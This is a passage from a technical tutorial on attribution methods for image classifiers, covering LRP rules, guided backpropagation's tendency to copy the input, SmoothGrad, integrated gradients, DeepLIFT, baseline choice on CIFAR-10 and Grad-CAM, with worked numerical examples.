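$$r_i = \sum_j \left(\alpha\,\frac{z_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{+}} - \beta\,\frac{z_{ij}^{-}}{\sum_k z_{kj}^{-}}\right) r_j, \qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here z⁺ is the contribution if it is positive and zero otherwise, and z⁻ is the same for negative contributions. With *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the two units receive 8 and −4. With *α* = 1 and *β* = 0, a setting called the z⁺ rule, they receive 4 and 0 because the negative contribution is dropped.

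Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues published in 2017, derives its rules from Taylor expansions of the individual units. For layers that follow a ReLU it arrives at the z⁺ rule. Pixels need a different rule because standardised pixel values can be negative. For a pixel value *xᵢ* between a minimum *lᵢ* and a maximum *hᵢ*, Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, give shares proportional to

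$$x_i w_{ij} - l_i w_{ij}^{+} - h_i w_{ij}^{-}$$

For a positive weight this equals *wᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *lᵢ*), and for a negative weight *wᵢⱼ*(*xᵢ* − *hᵢ*). Neither can be negative, so when the class score is positive, no pixel in the finished map is marked as evidence against the class.

### Why a sharp picture can be a copy of the input

A visualisation that explains the ship score should differ from one that explains the truck score. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) tested this on VGG-16, a 16-layer ImageNet network, in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*. For a photograph of a tabby cat, the plain gradient map changed greatly between classes, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps stayed almost the same. Over 10,000 ImageNet photographs, the average distance between the maps for two random classes was also much larger for the plain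 gradient.

Their explanation begins with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer, a ReLU and one dense layer, all with random weights. Let *y*ⱼ be a patch of the image, *w*ᵢ a filter and *V*ᵢⱼ the weight from that filter's output at patch *j* to the class score. What returns to the patch is

$$\sum_i h(V_{ij})\; w_i\;\mathbf{1}[w_i\cdot y_j>0]$$

with h(*V*) = *V* for the plain gradient and h(*V*) = max(0, *V*) for guided backpropagation.

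Imagine patches of two pixels and four filters: (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). The patch (1, 0) switches on (1, 1) and (1, −1), whose sum, (2, 0), points in exactly the direction of the patch. Now give these two filters output weights of 1 and −1. The plain gradient is (1, 1) − (1, −1) = (0, 2), which is perpendicular to the patch and contains nothing of it. Guided backpropagation discards the negative weight and returns (1, 1), which points partly along the patch. With many random filters the sideways parts average out. For filter weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and standard deviation *s*,

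$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\,\mathbf{1}[w\cdot y>0]\big] = \frac{s}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\;\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

Guided backpropagation multiplies this average by a positive number, whichever class it starts from. It therefore reproduces every patch, and together the copies form the photograph. The plain gradient multiplies the same average by weights with a mean of zero, which leaves noise.

The deconvnet has no forward condition, so it also gives noise in this network. Adding max-pooling largely replaces the missing condition, because the pooling layer sends the gradient to the largest activation in each neighbourhood, which usually belongs to a unit that is on. Nie and colleagues confirmed in experiments that the deconvnet picture became recognisable once they added pooling.

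Small filters help because recovering a short vector takes fewer random filters. For 3×3 filters on three colour channels, Nie and colleagues estimate that on the order of 1,000 filters suffice for an error below 0.1. All-CNN-C has 96 filters in its first layer, so the bound doesn't guarantee a good copy there, though the bound may be pessimistic. In their experiments, a convolutional layer with 64 larger filters gave a clearer picture than a dense layer with 70,000 units.

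The argument is less formal for trained networks, whose weights are not random. Their first-layer filters often respond to edges, so patches without edges drop out and the copy becomes partial, like the output of an edge detector. In VGG-16, the weights into different units of the first dense layer have very similar distributions. Nie and colleagues infer that backpropagating from any of these units gives nearly the same picture, so the result depends little on which units a class uses. All-CNN-C has no such dense layer, and its class maps come from 1×1 convolutions with separate weights for each class. Its guided maps may therefore depend more on the class than those of VGG-16.

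In another experiment, Nie and colleagues altered a photograph of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The guided backpropagation and deconvnet maps barely changed, but the plain gradient map changed significantly. This is good evidence against the two sharper methods but weaker evidence for the plain gradient, which can change sharply whenever ReLUs switch, even if the prediction stays the same. Guided backpropagation also does badly when the later layers have random weights, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) still uses it as the example of a modified backward rule that fails such checks.

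### Does Rectified Gradient escape the argument?

Kim and colleagues accept this criticism of deconvnet and guided backpropagation but say it doesn't apply to their method, Rectified Gradient. They argue that the product of activation and gradient does not have the Gaussian distribution that the proof assumes, and that their threshold varies from layer to layer. They also repeated the test with altered photographs on an ImageNet network and found large changes in the Rectified Gradient maps. In some examples the maps did not change noticeably, but neither did those of the other methods.

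Zheng and colleagues argue that the theorem's conclusion still holds when its assumptions are broken, and that guided backpropagation, Rectified Gradient, LRP with the z⁺ rule and deep Taylor decomposition all make the map more like the input. Their argument assumes random weights that favour no direction, but the weights need not be Gaussian. They say each rule does this by removing terms from the backward pass so that the sum of activation times gradient over a layer increases.

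Their claim about Rectified Gradient is too general. In the five-unit example, that sum is 7 under backpropagation and 9 under guided backpropagation, but only 6 under Rectified Gradient with a threshold of 5, because a high threshold removes positive terms as well as negative ones. Their measurements are therefore stronger evidence against Rectified Gradient. They applied each modified rule to more and more layers of VGG-16, starting from the output, and computed the cosine similarity between the map and the ImageNet photograph. The similarity rose for Rectified Gradient as it did for the other rules, and it was much higher with random weights than with trained ones. These results cast doubt on the claim that Rectified Gradient avoids copying the input, although a trained network clearly filters the copy.

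Zheng and colleagues suggest reading a guided backpropagation map as the part of the input that survives the network's filtering, not as a score for each pixel. To test this, they rescaled the maps to the range of normal images and fed them back into a ResNet-18 with 92.47% accuracy. The dataset is given as CIFAR-10 in the paper's text but as ImageNet in a figure caption, and the accuracy fits CIFAR-10 much better. The evidence for the predicted class stayed similar for some images and changed greatly for others, and the network made more mistakes on the second group. The maps thus retain something related to the decision, as a partial copy of the photograph might, but this doesn't mean that a pixel's brightness measures its importance.

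### How later layers lose their influence

For the z⁺ rule there is a more exact explanation. At each layer, the rule multiplies the relevance by a matrix *Z*⁺ whose entries are never negative. The complete map is a product of such matrices applied to the relevance at the output:

$$r_0 = Z_1^{+} Z_2^{+} \cdots Z_n^{+}\, r_n$$

Sixt and colleagues prove that a long product of non-negative matrices approaches a rank-one matrix *cγ*ᵀ, where *c* and *γ* are fixed vectors. Multiplying this matrix by any vector *v* gives (*γ*ᵀ*v*)*c*, a multiple of *c*. The later layers and the choice of class affect only the scalar *γ*ᵀ*v*, and rescaling the map for display removes that scalar's magnitude.

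A small case shows how fast this can happen. Suppose every layer has two units and the same matrix, which sends 70% of the first unit's relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, and 40% and 60% of the second unit's. Start once with all the relevance on the first unit, (1, 0), and once with all of it on the second, (0, 1):

| Layers passed | From (1, 0) | From (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
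| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) |

Each layer reduces the difference to 30% of its previous value, so after six layers it is below 0.001. If the two starting points represented ship and truck, their maps would now look identical. Each layer outputs a weighted average of the same few directions, which keeps narrowing the range of possible results. Negative entries can prevent this, which is why true gradients don't converge in the same way.

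The theorem concerns an infinite product and excludes limits in which a column is zero or two columns are orthogonal. Real networks have finitely many layers, but when Sixt and colleagues simulated products of positive matrices of the sizes found in VGG-16, the products converged to within numerical precision after seven multiplications. Convolutions mix positions more slowly than dense layers, and 1×1 convolutions do not mix them at all. The last two convolutional layers in a network like All-CNN-C could therefore still change how much relevance each region gets.

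To measure the effect, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, passed each back through the network and computed the cosine similarity of the results. A similarity of 1 means that the starting vector no longer affects the direction of the result. Their CIFAR-10 network had only six layers of weights, four convolutional and two dense, plus two max-pooling layers. Across 200 validation images with five random vectors each, the median similarity under the z⁺ rule still exceeded 0.999999. In convolutional layers they compared the channels at each position separately, so this result is weak evidence about shifts of relevance between positions. Their comparison of complete maps on VGG-16 is more informative about such shifts. For the methods that converged, the maps for the correct class and for a random class were almost identical.

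Their results for the two ImageNet networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, cover more methods:

| Method | Covered by the theorem | Later layers lose influence |
|---|---|---|
| LRP with the z⁺ rule, deep Taylor decomposition | yes | yes |
| LRP with *α* = 2, *β* = 1 | no | yes |
| deconvnet, guided backpropagation, Rectified Gradient | no | yes |
| basic LRP | no | no |
| DeepLIFT | no | no |

Rectified Gradient, which Sixt and colleagues ran with the recommended *q* = 98, is thus among the methods that fail. Their theorem does not explain why, because a rule that thresholds the gradient is not a fixed matrix multiplication, and they describe this as a different kind of failure. DeepLIFT, which passes back differences from a baseline image instead of derivatives, does not converge because it lets positive and negative relevance mix. When they kept the two separate, it converged as well. They also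 exempt methods that average true gradients, Grad-CAM, and methods that only change the input and observe the output, but note that all of these may have other faults.

Zheng and colleagues object that the rank-one account predicts no change in the map whatever happens to the top layers. When they deleted most of the weights in those layers instead of randomising them, the maps lost much of their content. But this result may not contradict the theorem, because deleting weights makes the matrices sparse and their columns more nearly orthogonal, which is close to the case the theorem excludes.

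One attempted fix uses basic LRP in the dense layers and an *α*, *β* rule in the convolutions. Randomising the weights of VGG-16 then changed the maps, but Sixt and colleagues found that it mostly changed the brightness of whole regions and left the fine detail the same. They suspect that the problem went unnoticed for so long partly because images in MNIST, CIFAR and ImageNet usually contain one object. An outline of the only ship in a photograph looks like a good explanation of the ship score, even if the truck score would have produced the same outline. Comparing the maps for two classes, as with the misclassified airplane, reveals the problem.

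## Multiplying by the input and averaging gradients

A pixel can have a gradient of zero even though it changed the score a great deal. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate this with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \max(0,\, 1-x)$$

In the simplest form of the saturation problem, *f* rises from 0 to 1 as *x* does, then stays at 1 for any larger *x*. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, so a plain gradient map would show this pixel as black, even though *f* would be 0 if *x* were 0.

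Gradient×input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients all keep the true derivative at every ReLU, so they avoid the faults of the modified backward rules. They multiply the gradient by the pixel values, average it over several images, or do both. Only integrated gradients recovers the rise from 0 to 1:

| Method at *x* = 2 | Calculation | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| plain gradient | slope at 2 | 0 |
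| gradient×input | 2 × 0 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, noise of 0.2 | probability that the noise takes *x* below 1 | 0.0000003 |
| integrated gradients from 0 | 2 × average slope of 0.5 | 1 |

### Gradient×input

Gradient×input multiplies each gradient value by the corresponding input value:

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}$$

Multiplying the gradient by the input takes one forward and one backward pass. In *Not Just A Black Box*, Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the score changes when the input is present instead of zero. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the product for each pixel would be exactly that pixel's term in the sum.

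In the two-pixel network from the section on plain gradients, the gradient at (1, 0.5) is (6, −3). The products of gradient and input are 6·1 = 6 and (−3)·0.5 = −1.5, which add up to the score of 4.5. At (1, 3), where the plain gradient map shows both pixels equally bright, the products are 1 and −3. This is better, but it still understates the difference, because setting the second pixel to zero changes the score eight times as much as setting the first to zero. No pair of attributions could match both effects and still sum to the score of −2.

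Multiplying by the input also makes a map look sharper, but part of that sharpness comes from the photograph. Smilkov and colleagues point out that a black and white edge in the image can produce an edge in the product even where the gradient has none. The outline can remain even when the network's weights are random. They also note that a pixel with a value of 0 never appears in the map. If 0 encodes black and a network correctly recognises a black ball on a white background, the ball will be missing from the map.

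### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad adds random noise to the image several times and averages the resulting gradient maps:

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \nabla S_c(x+\varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2)$$

SmoothGrad takes *n* forward and *n* backward passes. Smilkov and colleagues recommend a noise level *σ* of 10 to 20% of the range of pixel values, and they saw little change in the maps beyond 50 samples. They chose these settings by eye on ImageNet photographs, and the best noise level varied from image to image.

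Averaging the gradients of *S*ᶜ over noisy copies of an image gives the same result as differentiating the average score, so with many samples SmoothGrad gives the gradient of a smoothed *S*ᶜ. The smoothing removes abrupt jumps in the gradient. In the two-pixel network, the gradient jumped from (7, −4) to (1, −1) between (1, 1.99) and (1, 2.01). With noise of 0.2 on both pixels, the average gradients at these two points are about (4.05, −2.53) and (3.95, −2.47). Each average describes the neighbourhood of its image better than a single gradient would, though it is not the gradient at the image itself.

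Small noise can't correct saturation, however, because the noisy copies remain on the flat part of the function. Larger noise would reach the slope in the one-input example, but it would make the photograph harder to recognise.

Smilkov and colleagues also judged maps for 200 random images by eye and found SmoothGrad more coherent than plain gradients or integrated gradients, especially for objects on a uniform background. They leave open whether smoothing works for the reason they propose or because noise affects some textures more than others.

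Noise can also push pixel values outside the valid range. With a noise level of 20%, half the samples of a pure white pixel are brighter than white, as are 31% of the samples of a pixel at 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. For a mid-grey pixel, only about 1% of samples leave the range. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes much of the speckle that remains in SmoothGrad maps to these out-of-range samples and reports a share of this "inherent noise" as high as 12.62%. The problem is also relevant to CIFAR-10, where white ships and overcast skies are common.

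NoiseGrad adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad adds it to both. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses these methods together with SmoothGrad.

Captum's CIFAR-10 tutorial uses 100 noisy copies of the image, with a noise standard deviation of 0.2. This is a noise level of 10%, since the inputs range from −1 to 1. But the tutorial squares the attributions before averaging them, which preserves some of the fluctuation that SmoothGrad is meant to remove. This happens because the average of a squared quantity equals the square of its average plus its variance. For example, a pixel whose attribution alternates between 3 and −3 has an average of 0 but an average square of 9.

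### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients compares the image *x* with a baseline *x*′. It averages the gradient along the straight line between them and multiplies the result by the difference in pixel values:

$$A_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

With a black baseline, the images along the line are progressively brighter versions of the photograph. In the one-input example, the line runs from 0 to 2, and the slope is 1 over the first half and 0 over the second. Multiplying the average slope of 0.5 by the distance of 2 gives the full change of 1.

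In practice a sum over *m* points replaces the integral:

$$A_i \approx (x_i-x'_i)\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\Big(x'+\tfrac{k}{m}(x-x')\Big)$$

This takes *m* forward and *m* backward passes. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 points enough to come within 5%. The one-input example with *m* = 20 gives only 0.9, because the last point on the slope falls just short of the bend. Taking the gradient in the middle of each interval instead of at its end gives exactly 1, and costs nothing extra. For a CIFAR-10 network, the procedure is

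```
net.eval()
x  = (image - mean) / std
x0 = (0 - mean) / std            # black baseline
G  = 0
for k in 1 .. m:
    a = (k - 0.5) / m
    G = G + gradient of S[c] at x0 + a * (x - x0)
A = (x - x0) * G / m             # 3 × 32 × 32, signed
compare sum(A) with S[c](x) - S[c](x0)
```

The network is small enough to process all the points in one batch. To display the result, one should sum the three colour channels, because taking the largest absolute value across them would not preserve the total that the last line checks.

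That check relies on completeness, which takes two lines to prove. Let *h*(α) be the class score at position α on the line. By the chain rule, its derivative is the sum of the pixel differences times the gradients, so

$$\sum_i A_i = \int_0^1 h'(\alpha)\,d\alpha = h(1)-h(0) = S_c(x)-S_c(x')$$

The bends at the ReLUs don't affect this result, because *h* is continuous and the line crosses only finitely many of them. In Captum's tutorial, the sum of the attributions for the misclassified airplane differs from the required total by 0.0243. The tutorial doesn't print the total, so the error can't be expressed as a percentage of it.

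Sundararajan and colleagues had concluded that experiments couldn't separate the faults of an attribution method from those of the network or of the altered images used for testing. They therefore justified integrated gradients by axioms:

| Axiom | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity | If image and baseline differ in one value and have different scores, that value gets a non-zero attribution |
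| Dummy | A value that never affects the score gets zero |
| Implementation invariance | Two networks that compute the same function get the same attributions |
| Linearity | A weighted sum of two networks gets the same weighted sum of their attributions |
| Completeness | Attributions sum to the score for the image minus the score for the baseline |
| Symmetry | Two interchangeable inputs with equal values in both image and baseline get equal attributions |

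The plain gradient fails the sensitivity axiom in the one-input example, and guided backpropagation and the deconvnet also fail this axiom. Path methods integrate gradients along a path from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues cite a theorem by Eric Friedman, from the economics of cost sharing, and state that only these methods satisfy dummy, implementation invariance, linearity and completeness together. They also prove that the straight line is the only single path that preserves symmetry as well.

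The axioms still allow more than one answer, because averages over several paths can satisfy them all. Take the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a baseline of (0, 0). Integrated gradients attributes the whole change of 1 to x₁, because x₁ is the smaller value all along the straight line from the baseline to the input. The Shapley–Shubik method changes one input at a time and averages over both orders, which gives each input 0.5. It satisfies the same axioms, and Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either result is "somewhat subjective".

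Completeness alone is a weak constraint because it gives only one equation for 3,072 unknowns on a CIFAR-10 image. Wang and colleagues warn that axioms of this kind may be necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation, and a 2022 theorem shows that complete and linear methods can do no better than guessing on some simple questions about a network.

The original visual comparison is not strong evidence either. Sundararajan and colleagues compared maps by eye on an ImageNet network and found that integrated gradients reflected an image's distinctive features better than gradient×input. They used the attributions to scale the photograph's pixels for display, so some of the recognisable detail came from the photograph.

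### DeepLIFT

DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, also compares the image with a baseline, which they call a reference, but without visiting the points in between. It runs the network once on each and records how much every unit changed. A single backward pass then divides the change in the score among the pixels. Convolutions pass the signal back through their weights, as usual. At a ReLU, the Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the two changes:

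$$m = \frac{\Delta a}{\Delta z}$$

Here Δ*z* is the change in the ReLU's input and Δ*a* is the change in its output. In the one-input example, *z* = 1 − *x* goes from 1 to −1 and the output goes from 1 to 0, so the ratio Δ*a*/Δ*z* is 0.5. Multiplying this by the two weights of −1 and the input difference of 2 gives an attribution of 1, the same value that integrated gradients gives.

Using changes also avoids sudden jumps in the scores. Consider a ReLU that computes max(0, x − 10). At x = 9.99, gradient×input assigns 0 to the input. At x = 10.01, it assigns 10.01 to the input and −10 to the bias, although the output has only risen to 0.01. DeepLIFT assigns 0.01 to the input at that point.

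The saving in passes comes at the price of implementation invariance. For pixels that are never negative, these two formulas always give the same value:

$$\max(0,\,x_1-1-x_2) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \max\big(0,\;\max(0,\,x_1-1)-x_2\big)$$

At (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0), the Rescale rule gives (1.5, −0.5) for the first and (2, −1) for the second. Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Sundararajan and colleagues object to such differences because two training runs could produce the same function with different weights. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* reports the known result that the Rescale rule approaches integrated gradients when the steps from baseline to input are small, so the disagreement comes from taking one large step.

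Shrikumar and colleagues offer a second rule, RevealCancel, for inputs that cancel each other. It considers the positive and negative changes to a unit separately, each with and without the other. For min(x₁, x₂), it gives each input half the result, as Shapley–Shubik does.

They compared the methods on an MNIST network with 99.2% accuracy. For 1,000 images, they erased up to 157 pixels chosen to turn one digit into another, such as an 8 into a 3, and measured how far the scores moved towards the target. RevealCancel did better than the Rescale rule and all the other methods. Integrated gradients did about as well as gradient×input, whether it used 5 or 10 intervals. They infer from this that saturation is uncommon on MNIST. This may not hold for CIFAR-10, so saturation has to be measured for the network in question.

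### When integrated gradients equals gradient×input

In a ReLU network without biases, the two methods give the same map if the baseline is zero. Multiplying an image by a positive number *t* multiplies every convolution's output by *t*. A ReLU preserves this scaling, because max(0, *tz*) = *t* max(0, *z*), and so do pooling and averaging. The class score therefore scales too:

$$S_c(tx) = t\,S_c(x) \qquad \text{for } t>0$$

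No ReLU switches on or off between the zero image and *x*, so the gradient is the same at every point on the line. The average gradient is then the gradient at *x*, and

$$A_i = x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}, \qquad \sum_i x_i\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i} = S_c(x)$$

This is why the products added up to exactly 4.5 in the two-pixel network, which has no biases. DeepLIFT's Rescale rule gives the same map because all reference activations are zero, so its ratio is 1 for an active ReLU and 0 for an inactive one. Shrikumar and colleagues showed in 2016 that basic LRP also matches gradient×input in networks with biases, provided the biases count towards the total that LRP divides up.

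Most real networks have biases. Batch normalisation adds a constant to each feature map in evaluation mode, which acts as a bias even if the convolution has none. For a ReLU network and a zero baseline, any difference between integrated gradients and gradient×input comes from these constants. The one-input example also depends on them, because without biases a score can't level off as the image brightens. Comparing the sum of *xᵢ* times the gradient with the class score takes one backward pass and helps show whether the biases matter for a given image. If the sum is far from the score, integrated gradients are worth computing. If it is close, the two maps may still differ, because the biases' effects can cancel in the total.

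### Choosing a baseline on CIFAR-10

Software often uses an all-zero input as the default baseline, but this seldom represents a black image. Data loaders for CIFAR-10 usually subtract the average colour from each image, so a zero input represents a uniform image of that colour. Captum's tutorial subtracts 0.5 and then divides by 0.5, so zero is mid-grey, and the black image that Sundararajan and colleagues recommend has a value of −1 in every channel. Gradient×input also implicitly uses zero as its baseline, so shifting all the inputs by a constant changes its map.

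Integrated gradients gives zero attribution to any input value that equals its baseline, however the network uses that value. A ship's dark hull is therefore invisible in the map when the baseline is black, and a grey warship can disappear when the baseline is the average colour.

The two-pixel network shows how much depends on this choice. All three rows explain the same score of −2 for the image (1, 3):

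| Baseline | Score at baseline | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 1.5 | −5 | −3.5 |
| (1, 1) | 3 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

Each row is complete and correct for the question it answers. The first pixel gets zero in the last row because its value equals the baseline's.

Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline that has a score near zero and contains no signal. Their scores are probabilities, and near-zero probabilities are easy to find on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10 has ten, so for any baseline at least one class must have a probability of 0.1 or more, and a small network may classify a black image as a ship with high confidence. The ship attributions would then sum to nearly zero or to a negative number. Printing all ten baseline scores before interpreting a map would reveal this problem.

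If the baseline is a blurred copy of the photograph, it keeps the colours and rough shapes, so the map shows what the fine detail adds. A plain sky hardly changes under blurring and gets almost no attribution, even if the network relies on its colour. Shrikumar described the effect on a CIFAR-10 model in 2018, in the discussion thread *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*. The outlines of objects stood out with a blurred reference, while a black one gave more confusing maps, possibly because the network also used colour. She advised choosing a reference that keeps the properties one doesn't care about and scrambles the ones one does. By that rule, a blurred image is suitable for studying shape but not colour.

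Averaging over several baselines makes the result less dependent on any one of them. *Attribution in Scale and Space* (2020) describes an earlier proposal to average the maps computed with a black and a white baseline image. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) explains that expected gradients and DeepSHAP extend integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, respectively, to a distribution of baselines, such as training images. The attributions then sum to the score for the image minus the average score for the baselines.

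Averaging the attributions from black and white baselines doesn't fully remove the blind spot. If the score were a weighted sum, a pixel with weight *w* and value *x* would get an attribution of *wx* from the black baseline and *w*(*x* − 1) from the white one. The average is *w*(*x* − 0.5), the same as a mid-grey baseline would give, so mid-grey pixels would get zero attribution. In a real network, the gradients differ along the lines from the two baselines to the image, so the cancellation is only partial. Using training images as baselines and averaging the results similarly tends to suppress pixels close to the average image.

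| Baseline | Input after standardisation | Pixels that get little or nothing | What the attributions add up to |
|---|---|---|---|
| black | −mean/std | black | score minus score for a black image |
| average colour | 0 | average-coloured | score minus score for a uniform image |
| blurred copy | depends on the photograph | those in smooth areas | score lost through blurring |
| many training images | varies | often those near the average image | score minus average score |

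### Curved and weighted paths

The baseline does not settle the map, because the route from it matters as well. From (0, 0) to (1, 3) in the two-pixel network, one could change the first pixel and then the second, or the reverse:

| Route | First pixel | Second pixel | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| straight line | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| first pixel, then second | 6 | −8 | −2 |
| second pixel, then first | 1 | −3 | −2 |
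| average of both orders | 3.5 | −5.5 | −2 |

All four are complete, so we can't use completeness to choose between them. On a photograph, the straight line also passes through faint or greyish images that were not in the training data, and we may learn little about real photographs from the gradients there.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) proposes a path of its own and reviews earlier alternatives, which address several distinct problems:

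| Method | Path | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Guided IG | at each step, moves the pixels with the smallest gradients | noisy gradients in strongly curved regions |
| Blur IG | gradually removes a Gaussian blur | intermediate images that ignore spatial scale |
| IG² | follows steep gradients | saturated stretches |
| Adversarial Gradient Integration | passes through adversarial examples | choice of a fixed baseline |
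| Stick-breaking Path Integration | averages over random paths | variance between paths |
| Enhanced IG, Manifold IG | stays within what a generative model can produce | intermediate images unlike the data |

The last approach needs a generative model trained on suitable images, and faults in that model could affect the map. Blur IG needs no separate baseline image, but its path still begins with an extremely blurred photograph, so the map depends on that starting point.

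Another group of methods keeps the straight line but weights its points unequally. *Path-Weighted Integrated Gradients for Interpretable Dementia Classification* (2025) multiplies the gradient at position α by a chosen weight *g*(α). Unless the weight is 1 everywhere, the attributions generally no longer sum to the difference between the two scores. The paper applies the method to dementia classification, which tells us little about how it would perform on CIFAR-10 images.

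*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) arrives at a weighted path from the problem of choosing a baseline. It draws many baselines from the line between the original one and the image, then averages their maps. A baseline at position *s* uses only the gradients between *s* and 1. A gradient at position α therefore counts in proportion to the share of baselines that lie before it. If the baselines are evenly spread, its weight is α:

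$$A_i = (x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1 \alpha\,\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial x_i}\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

One integral thus replaces the set of baselines. The attributions sum to the image's score minus the average score along the path, so they fall short of completeness by that average minus the baseline's score. The weighting emphasises images close to the photograph, which helps only if the important changes occur there. Otherwise, saturation can return. In the one-input example, all the change happens in the first half of the path, where the weights are low, and the attribution drops from 1 to 0.25.

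A third option is to divide each small change in the score among the pixels differently. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) describes a general scheme in which the pixels' shares are never negative and add up to 1 at every step. Integrated gradients corresponds approximately to shares proportional to the gradient, and Important Direction Gradient Integration (IDGI) to shares proportional to its square. For gradients of 3 and 1, the first rule gives 75% and 25%, and the second gives 90% and 10%. Integrated gradients fits the scheme only loosely because it also accounts for how far each pixel moves and can give pixels negative shares.

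Squared gradients concentrate the map on fewer pixels and remove the blind spot at the baseline colour. They do so by crediting pixels that have not changed. In the two-pixel network, going from (1, 1) to (1, 3) changes only the second pixel and lowers the score by 5. Integrated gradients assigns the full −5 to the second pixel, whereas IDGI assigns about −3.5 to the unchanged first pixel and −1.5 to the second.

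## Grad-CAM on small feature maps

The methods described so far give each pixel an attribution. Class activation mapping (CAM) and its generalisation, Grad-CAM, instead give one to each cell of a late feature map, then enlarge the grid to the size of the image. The resulting maps are smooth and usually differ between classes. On CIFAR-10, however, the grid may have 36 cells or fewer, and enlarging it adds apparent detail that the network never computed.

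### Class activation mapping

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks with a particular ending. The last convolutional layer produces several feature maps, the network averages each map to a single number, and one linear layer turns these averages into class scores. If *A*ᵏ is feature map *k*, *Z* the number of cells in it and *w* its weight for class *c*, then, leaving out the bias,

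$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} M^c_{ij}, \qquad M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w_k^c A^k_{ij}$$

The grid *M*ᶜ is the class activation map. The score is the average of its cells, so each cell shows how much its position adds to or subtracts from the score.

For All-CNN-C there is nothing to calculate, because the 36 numbers in layer 9's ship map are already the class activation map for "ship".

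Networks with several dense layers at the end have no such map. Zhou and colleagues replaced these layers with averaging and a single linear layer, then retrained the networks. In most cases, this lowered accuracy on ImageNet by 1 to 2 percentage points.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, made the retraining unnecessary by taking the weights from gradients:

1. Choose a convolutional layer, usually the last, and keep its feature maps from the forward pass.
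2. Compute the gradient of the class score with respect to every cell of those maps.
3. Average the gradient over each map to get one weight per map.
4. Add up the maps, each multiplied by its weight, and set negative cells to zero.
5. Enlarge the grid to the size of the image.

The third and fourth steps are

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \max\Big(0,\;\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

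In a network that ends in averaging and a linear layer, as most residual networks (ResNets) do, the gradient at every cell of map *k* is *w*/*Z*, and so is its average. Grad-CAM at the last layer therefore gives max(0, *M*ᶜ)/*Z*. Rescaling for display removes the factor 1/*Z*, so the result differs from CAM only in that the ReLU sets negative cells to zero.

The ReLU removes regions that count against the class. Selvaraju and colleagues found that leaving it out raised the object localisation error on ImageNet from 59.65% to 74.98%. With the ReLU, however, the cells no longer average to the class score, and the map is blank if every weighted sum is negative. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) shows a nearly black Grad-CAM map for a silicon wafer with a defect at its centre. Printing the grid before the ReLU would show whether negative sums or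 near-zero weights caused the dark map.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose a layer has two feature maps with four cells each. The gradient of the class score is 2 at the top left of the first map and zero elsewhere in it, and −1 everywhere in the second:

$$A^1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix},\quad G^1=\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\quad A^2=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\1&0\end{pmatrix},\quad G^2=\begin{pmatrix}-1&-1\\-1&-1\end{pmatrix}$$

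The average gradients are 0.5 and −1, so Grad-CAM gives

$$\max\left(0,\;0.5\,A^1 - A^2\right)=\max\left(0,\begin{pmatrix}0.5&-3\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}\right)=\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

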